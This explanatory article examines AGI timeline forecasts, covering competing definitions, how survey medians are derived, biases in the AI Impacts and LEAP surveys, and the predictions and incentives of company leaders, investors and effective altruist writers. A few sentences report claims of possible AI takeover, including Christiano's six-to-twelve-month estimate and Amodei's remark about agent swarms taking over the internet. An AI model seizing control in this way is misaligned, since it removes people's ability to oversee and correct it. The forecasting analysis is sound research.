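# How industry and effective altruist expectations of AGI shape public discussion of AI timelines

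## What is an AGI timeline, and who publishes them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such AI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. People who expect AGI within about ten years are said to have "short timelines", whether they welcome or dread it.

Leaders of AI companies and their investors have mostly predicted AGI sooner than AI researchers do in broad surveys. So have many funders and writers connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good and that pays for much of the work on AI safety. These people have money and an audience, and their forecasts circulate widely. Their forecasts may also have been more accurate than the researchers'. Whether a forecast spread because of who made it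 is a separate question from whether it was right, and answering either requires knowing what the forecaster predicted.

### Three definitions, three dates

Forecasters who discuss AI timelines are often dating different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed six, ranging from the building of a system with particular abilities, through the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. Most AGI forecasts concern the abilities of a system, but their definitions differ enough to move a date by decades.

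The best-known definition of AGI is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean just over half of all work or nearly all of it, and the charter sets no limit on cost and doesn't make clear how much physical labour counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. A newer set of OpenAI principles, described in heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), focuses less on a future AGI and more on the present.

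Academic surveys often avoid the term "AGI". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. Respondents had to exclude work for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

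The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a third, much more detailed definition. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

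Suppose someone expects AI to outperform people at just over half of all paid work, by value, in 2029, but with enormous running costs. She expects it to do so in the last difficult office professions in 2034, by which time costs will have fallen below LEAP's ceiling. She does not expect robots to beat electricians and plumbers on both quality and price until 2048. From these same expectations, she could give a date of 2029 under a loose reading of OpenAI's charter, 2034 under LEAP's definition, or 2048 for HLMI.

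Real respondents show an even wider spread. In the same 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but not until 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two milestones look almost identical, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

Some critics think vague definitions of AGI benefit the people who use them. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that these definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who claim to be building it. Its strongest example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. The criticism applies somewhat to OpenAI's charter but much less to LEAP's definition, which specifies a percentile, a share of tasks and a price. But a headline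 such as "AGI by 2050" leaves out the survey's definition, so readers rely on whatever they already took AGI to mean.

### How forecasters state a date

A careful timeline assigns probabilities across many years. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers they surveyed how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

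Newspapers usually want one date, but a forecaster can take several from the same probability curve. The median is the date by which the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. The mode is the single most likely year of arrival. The invented forecast below shows how far apart the median and mode can be.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---:|---:|
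| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 9% | 26% |
| 2030 | 7% | 33% |
| 2031 | 6% | 39% |
| 2032 | 5% | 44% |
| 2033 | 4% | 48% |
| 2034 | 3% | 51% |
| 2035–2100 | 34% in total, at most 3% in any year | 85% |
| After 2100, or never | 15% | – |

In this forecast, the most likely year for AGI is 2028, but the median is 2034 because much of the probability is in a long tail of later dates. The forecaster can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year while giving an 83% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

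In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known author, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028, and the median of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers reported a large delay. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Washington Post, for example, had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with his new median. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group conceded that it had not displayed its earlier medians very prominently.

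A median date may also assume that AGI will arrive. In the invented forecast, there is a 15% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median is the year when the running total passes 42.5%, which is half of the remaining 85%. That happens in 2032, two years before the ordinary median.

LEAP's published date is conditional in this way. The institute asked experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, assuming it does, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" clearly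 overstates what the panel said.

Forecasts can depend on other conditions that are easy to overlook. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They assumed there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they were calling for one.

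### Whose forecasts compete

Company leaders see unreleased systems before almost anyone else, and they need to raise money. Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies in the hope of very large returns, have a similar interest in AGI being very profitable and arriving soon. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls venture capital a key force behind the promotion of AGI and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a venture capitalist. The paper is a theoretical reading of public statements, so it can show a motive and a style of talk but can't measure how many people those statements have persuaded.

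EA's funders and writers became interested in timelines mainly because they worried about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, did its own research on the subject. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of old predictions to inform the funder's work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of EA, writes for a wider readership. Some people who write about timelines in these circles would not accept the EA label.

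Academic researchers' timelines reach the public mostly as survey averages. These researchers know the technology, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* rightly notes that someone can publish papers on one type of algorithm without being good at predicting a whole field. Professional forecasters, including superforecasters and the users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, have shown skill on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. That skill may not extend to an unprecedented event decades away. Metaculus also seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI.

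Journalists rarely produce their own forecasts. They choose whose date to print and how many of the caveats to include. For example, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a Defense One article, says that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

These six groups overlap, so their views are not fully independent. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before writing *AI 2027*. Lifland helped to lead Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, so he appears in 80,000 Hours' review both as a forecaster and as an author of *AI 2027*. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, lists among its authors the academic Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in AI companies who also funds AI safety work. The record of past forecasts has a similar problem. Of 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined,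 18 came from one tight-knit group of futurists and 23 from a single interviewer's series. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which one of those futurists had co-founded, assembled the original collection.

Forecasters also pick up beliefs through these contacts. Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2038 to 2035 during the first half of 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's account of its past forecasts, Lifland no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Lifland may have learned from well-informed colleagues or absorbed their bias, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

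### Two meanings of optimism

"Optimism" about AI can mean expecting AGI soon or expecting it to go well. Many company leaders and investors are optimists in both senses. Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment group SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and would open a "golden age". Hanna and Bender quote the speech at the start of their essay. OpenAI is more guarded in *Built for broad benefit*, saying that it is optimistic about AI because of what the technology could do for human prosperity, but also "clear-eyed about the risks".

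Many EA writers expect AGI just as soon and fear the result. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also wants a pause, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. LEAP's experts expect AGI later, with a conditional median of 2050, and lean toward optimism about AI. Of these experts, 57.5% expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

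Hanna and Bender see hopes of abundance and fears of extinction as two versions of one belief, since both treat AGI as real and near. That accurately describes what the two camps assume, but it leaves out how differently they act on the belief. Son was announcing an investment in AI infrastructure, while Lifland and colleagues were asking the industry to stop.

### Predictions from the 1960s and 1970s

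Short timelines predate the venture capital now funding AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers often date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960 and found it milder in context, since Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Darrach (1970), in Life magazine, attributed the period's most extreme prediction to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, quoting him as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, though he had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave a longer median estimate of fifty years. These academics also had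 a patron, the US military, which provided most federal support for AI according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The report adds that researchers' bold visions became "magnified into excessive claims" on their way to the public. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, considers the promises of Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell instrumental in shaping the field. The early predictions failed, but that is weak evidence against today's, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of recent forecasts and found that most had underestimated progress.

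## What do AI researchers say when they are surveyed?

In broad surveys, AI researchers' median dates for human-level AI mostly fall around the middle of this century or later, well after the dates many company leaders and EA writers give. But changing the wording of a question can move the researchers' answers by decades. Researchers also disagree widely with one another, and most of those invited to take part never reply.

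### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher is Katja Grace. Its published surveys date from 2016, 2022 and 2023 and use almost identical questions, so they are easy to compare. For the first two, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

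AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports on the most recent of these waves. The group found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of those who had published at the six venues the year before. In a pilot, it offered payment to 1,003 of them and nothing to another 1,003, and after comparing response rates it decided to offer everyone $50. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question, 15% of those whose addresses worked.

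Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so 1,714 people gave a forecast for HLMI and 774 gave one for the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into one probability curve for each milestone. The table gives the year in which each curve reaches 50%.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
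| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. The wider range of venues doesn't explain the change, since authors from the new and old venues held similar opinions. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Grace and colleagues also mention two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and governments' efforts to begin regulating AI. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because they had seen better systems, or because the people around them had become more excited or more alarmed. The survey can't separate these causes, so it is hard to treat the researchers' dates as independent of the public discussion.

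Researchers' timelines have lengthened as well as shortened. Their forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier. The newer forecasts also gave later dates for 15 of 18 narrower tasks that the 2016 survey covered. Even between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing bestselling fiction, moved earlier by only one year on average. Researchers expected most of these tasks to become feasible within about a decade, so those dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI.

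### Similar milestones, 69 years apart

In all three waves, researchers put full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, more than sixty years after HLMI, which covers every task. But the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks.

AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups. But the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, people had to forecast when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to become automatable and say when that would happen.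 Picturing such a job may well lead people to give a later date than thinking about "every task" in the abstract, though this explanation is unproven.

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation was already present in the raw survey answers, before any statistical processing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that among respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of each, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation.

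A second framing effect appears within each question. Respondents give later dates when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked in what year it will reach a given likelihood, as they also did in 2016. For HLMI, the first format produced a 50% chance after 34 years (2057) and the second after 17 years (2040). The published date of 2047 combines the two. The shift since 2022 is more convincing because even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

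The format of a question can matter far more when the probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a survey that the institute published in 2023. When respondents were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they were asked for it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace responds to this kind of worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which addresses critics of the method. She knows of only one case of such an extreme effect. She also argues that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 and not 5. That is a reasonable defence of the 5% figure, but it doesn't show which format produces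 better forecasts.

Articles about the survey rarely report both milestones. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is very small, but these articles favoured the earlier date. Accounts of the survey can also misstate the definition of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, correctly reports a gap of about 69 years between the two dates, but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey asked about every task, and required machines to be better and cheaper than human workers.

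### How three answers become one curve

A typical respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma curve to these answers. The curve starts at 0% today and rises towards 100%, and two numbers control its shape. Grace and colleagues choose the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the fitted ones.

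If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the individual curves, the combined forecast for year t is their ordinary average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally can't match all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fitted curves misrepresent what people said. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. Every gamma curve also eventually gets to 100%. If a researcher gives HLMI a low probability in 50 years' time because they think it may never arrive, the fitted curve still implies that it eventually will.

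How the curves are combined matters much more. Suppose three people give HLMI a 4%, a 20% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is 38% but the median is 20%, because the size of the highest estimate affects the mean and not the median. AI Impacts uses the mean. Adamczewski used the median and also pooled the questions on HLMI and full automation with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two ways of asking the same thing. This produced a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

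The same survey can support 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean, so 2073 isn't a correction of the other two dates. Pooling the two questions at least stops people from picking whichever milestone suits them.

Researchers also disagree more than a single date suggests. In the pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. When asked about occupations, respondents formed two large clusters for the years 2080 and 2100, one giving a chance near 0% and the other near 100%. An average date such as 2116 therefore falls between what the two groups expect. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average. A large survey would produce a narrow band even if respondents disagreed widely, so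 readers can mistake it for a sign of agreement.

### Is AGI inevitable, and will scaling produce it?

Two other large surveys asked about AGI by name but did not ask when it would arrive. One went to members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% considered designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly.

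The 76% figure is evidence that many respondents doubt one method of reaching AGI. A respondent could believe that larger versions of existing systems will never amount to AGI and still expect a new kind of training to produce it by 2030. It's also hard to say how much a system can change before it stops being a "current approach". The figure does count against forecasts that rely only on scaling up existing systems.

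O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a much larger survey. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers on the repository arXiv since 2020 and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers only the 4,260 people who finished it and gave their consent, or about 4.3% of those invited.

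Of these researchers, 51% agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey gave no definition of AGI and no deadline, so people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2200 could both agree. The result is still some evidence against the claim that belief in AGI is confined to companies and EA, because about half of a sample that mostly works in universities and research organisations shares it. But about a quarter of the sample disagreed that AGI is inevitable, while many company leaders treat it as only a matter of timing.

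Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable had different worries from those who didn't. When asked what worried them most about AI, 2% of those who thought it inevitable named hype, compared with 10% of the others. Existential risk and the alignment of AI with human values were named by 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of the others. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than the powerful people who dominate public debate. Their survey shows a wide range of opinion among researchers, but it didn't include executives or investors, so the comparison relies on what those people say in public.

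In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in early November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy view doesn't show when they expect AGI, because someone might support a slowdown if they think AGI is close or if they think existing systems already do harm.

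### The LEAP panel and its date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP because, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), there was "little work systematically mapping the full spectrum of views" about AI. Unlike the surveys above, LEAP includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, and it surveys the same people every month or so, so readers can see who has changed their mind.

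The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part in the first wave in the summer of 2025. In both waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The returning experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their forecasts very little over the nine months, but 15% raised theirs and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

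In the same wave, the experts forecast AGI, giving an 80% chance that the panel agrees before 2100. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance that it agrees by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

For the experts, the overall chance by any year is 0.8 multiplied by the conditional chance, so it reaches 0.5 when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, or 62.5%. This lies halfway between the 50% that the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% that they gave for 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between those years, the answer is:

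2050 + (62.5 − 50) / (75 − 50) × 15 = 2057.5

| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The calculation spreads probability evenly across the years, but forecasts of this kind usually give each later year a little less probability than the one before, so the date is probably slightly too late. The larger problem is that it assumes the median expert on one question is also the median expert on the other, which may not be true.

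In each of two invented panels of three people, the median chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and the median chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, is 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%.

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panel A, Ana | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Panel A, Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Panel A, Chloe | 40% | 20% | 8% |
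| Panel B, Dev | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Panel B, Ella | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Panel B, Finn | 40% | 80% | 32% |

In Panel A, the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest, and the median overall chance really is 40%, compared with only 32% in Panel B. To find the true median for LEAP, someone would have to multiply each expert's own answers together before taking the median.

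The event being forecast is an agreement among panellists that AGI has arrived. This agreement could come years after AGI itself, since panellists would need evidence about every primarily non-physical occupation. It could also come early, if impressive demonstrations persuade people before the systems meet the definition. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a second definition of AGI, as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher level of skill than the main one, but it doesn't mention cost or require success in every occupation.

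In the first wave of LEAP, experts considered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and forecast what share of the panel would later judge that each had happened. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* reported the average expert's answer for this scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that forecasting the panel's judgment isn't the same as giving a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23%. The institute accepted the criticism and revised its report.

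The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids that mistake because respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree. Readers still have to remember whose agreement the forecast is about.

### Who answers, and who pays

Most researchers who receive these surveys don't answer them. If those who do answer have unusual views, a large sample won't correct the bias. Suppose the 15% who answered the AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the other 85% would have given it 30%. The average for everyone surveyed would then be 33%. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued in a reply that researchers who aren't worried about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

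Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation. Mitchell suggested to Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that people with less email or a stronger wish to be heard, often junior researchers, would be more likely to respond. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. The response rates give some support to the point about seniority, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was.

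Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the group worked hard to prevent this bias and that the remaining bias is probably small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions didn't drive many away. The 15% response rate also looks respectable for a survey of this size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%.

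She also looked for signs that people worried about AI had skewed the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the 5% figure. But it concerns risk rather than dates, so it doesn't rule out that people with short timelines were more willing to answer.

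People who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. A perfectly representative sample might therefore, if anything, have produced an earlier date.

Grace has weaker evidence on the effect of the group's public image. In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a reader noticed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, and asked whether it had affected who took part. The reply was that the group probably had no data. In the FAQ, Grace adds that she tried several combinations of logos in 2022 and got similar response rates of 8–9% before sending reminders, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Similar rates would not show that the logos had no effect on who took part, because a logo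 could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics.

Critics also object to how the work is funded. Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds have supported AI Impacts, and Scientific American quotes researchers who think the questions reflect effective altruist concerns. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many came from an "existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

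Grace answers the charge of pleasing funders by saying that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the group has little reason to court anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, to reduce bias. She writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please funders. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she told Scientific American about the suspicion that AI Impacts is simply an EA project.

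These answers deal well with the accusation that AI Impacts would distort its results, and the results support her. A sponsor who wanted to spread short timelines would be unlikely to choose 2047, let alone 2116. Funding can still have a subtler effect, because if surveys about human-level AI and extinction are easy to fund, there will be more of them, and their questions will influence what people discuss. AI Impacts thanks Will MacAskill, a founder of the EA movement, and Jaan Tallinn, among others, for help with the 2023 survey. Their help makes the choice of topics less independent of EA than a survey of university researchers might suggest, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

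The choice of question strongly affects survey results. O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only about 3% mentioned existential risk. Headlines about the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, mostly reported a 5% chance of extinction. These findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

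### How well can researchers forecast?

Grace and colleagues warn against treating researchers' predictions as a reliable guide. Grace writes in the FAQ that researchers' dates are so widely spread that most individuals must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's average could still be good. LEAP's experts are divided too. In 2025 they forecast the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Grace still argues for surveying researchers, on the grounds that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

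A good forecasting record doesn't seem to help much with AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviewed forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI and other risks. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. These errors suggest that the surveys' dates may be too late, though a test score a few years away is much easier to forecast than AGI.

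A more practical problem is that the data is old. People still quote 2047 as what AI researchers think, but the answers behind it date from October 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024. Grace's FAQ, written about a year later, described the results as "coming soon", and the group does not appear to have published them since. The University College London survey dates from mid-2024. LEAP's eighth wave is the most recent of these surveys to give dates for AGI. The ninth, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, was instead about the harm that AI might do.

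Even survey results from the spring of 2026 are already old for this field. In the eighth wave, experts forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person takes. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model.

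## What have company leaders and investors predicted, and what do they gain?

Most leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI expect AGI, or something beyond it, well before 2047, the combined forecast in AI Impacts' last published survey. Many of them also profit when others expect it soon. But some gave similar dates before they had a company to promote, and executives at several equally large firms have played down the idea.

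### What they predicted

Each row of the table below starts from a public statement by the speaker. Shane Legg posted a forecast on his personal blog in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google now owns. Altman's prediction comes from his essay *The Intelligence Age*, and that of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke to the broadcaster CNBC, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke to WIRED magazine. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, spoke on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Son spoke at a SoftBank conference. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints in full two predictions by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI.

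| Speaker | Date | Milestone | Horizon | Later statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2009 | "human level AGI" | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | October 2023: a 50% chance by 2028 |
| Nadella | June 2023 | AGI | No date; "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" | February 2025: for a company to declare AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking" |
| Son | October 2023 | AGI, ten times as intelligent as all people combined | Within ten years | June 2024: superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than people within about ten years. January 2025: AGI "very, very soon" |
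| LeCun | March 2024 | Human-level AI | At least ten years, probably much longer | Late 2025: still arguing that language models alone won't lead there |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | "around the end of next year", meaning 2025 | August 2026: superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027. September 2026: better than people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. November 2026: superintelligence "has arrived" |
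| Altman | September 2024 | "superintelligence" | "a few thousand days", or longer | July 2026: the singularity has arrived. December 2026: "on the eve of the singularity" |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026, or much later | January 2026: perhaps only one or two years away. September 2026: within 6–12 months, AI able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet |
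| Hassabis | March 2025 | AI with all the complicated capabilities that people have | Five to ten years | January 2026: about a 50% chance by the end of the decade |

Hassabis is one of the more cautious company leaders, yet he gives AGI a 50% chance by about 2030. LEAP's experts overall don't put the chance at 50% until the late 2050s. The two definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 25 years.

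Some predictions also commit the speaker to more than others. Legg gave a probability distribution, which shows how likely he thought any particular year was. Altman's "few thousand days" could mean 2,000 days, which would end in March 2030, or 4,000, which would end in September 2035, and he added in the same essay that it might take longer.

By the second half of 2026, several of these people had moved from talking about AGI to talking about what comes after it. In July, Altman was already speaking of the singularity in the present tense, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), but in a podcast released on 6 December he described humanity as only "on the eve" of it. Sanders (2026) explains in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the word refers to a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand,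 and that it has no agreed threshold. Without one, it is hard to hold Altman to either statement.

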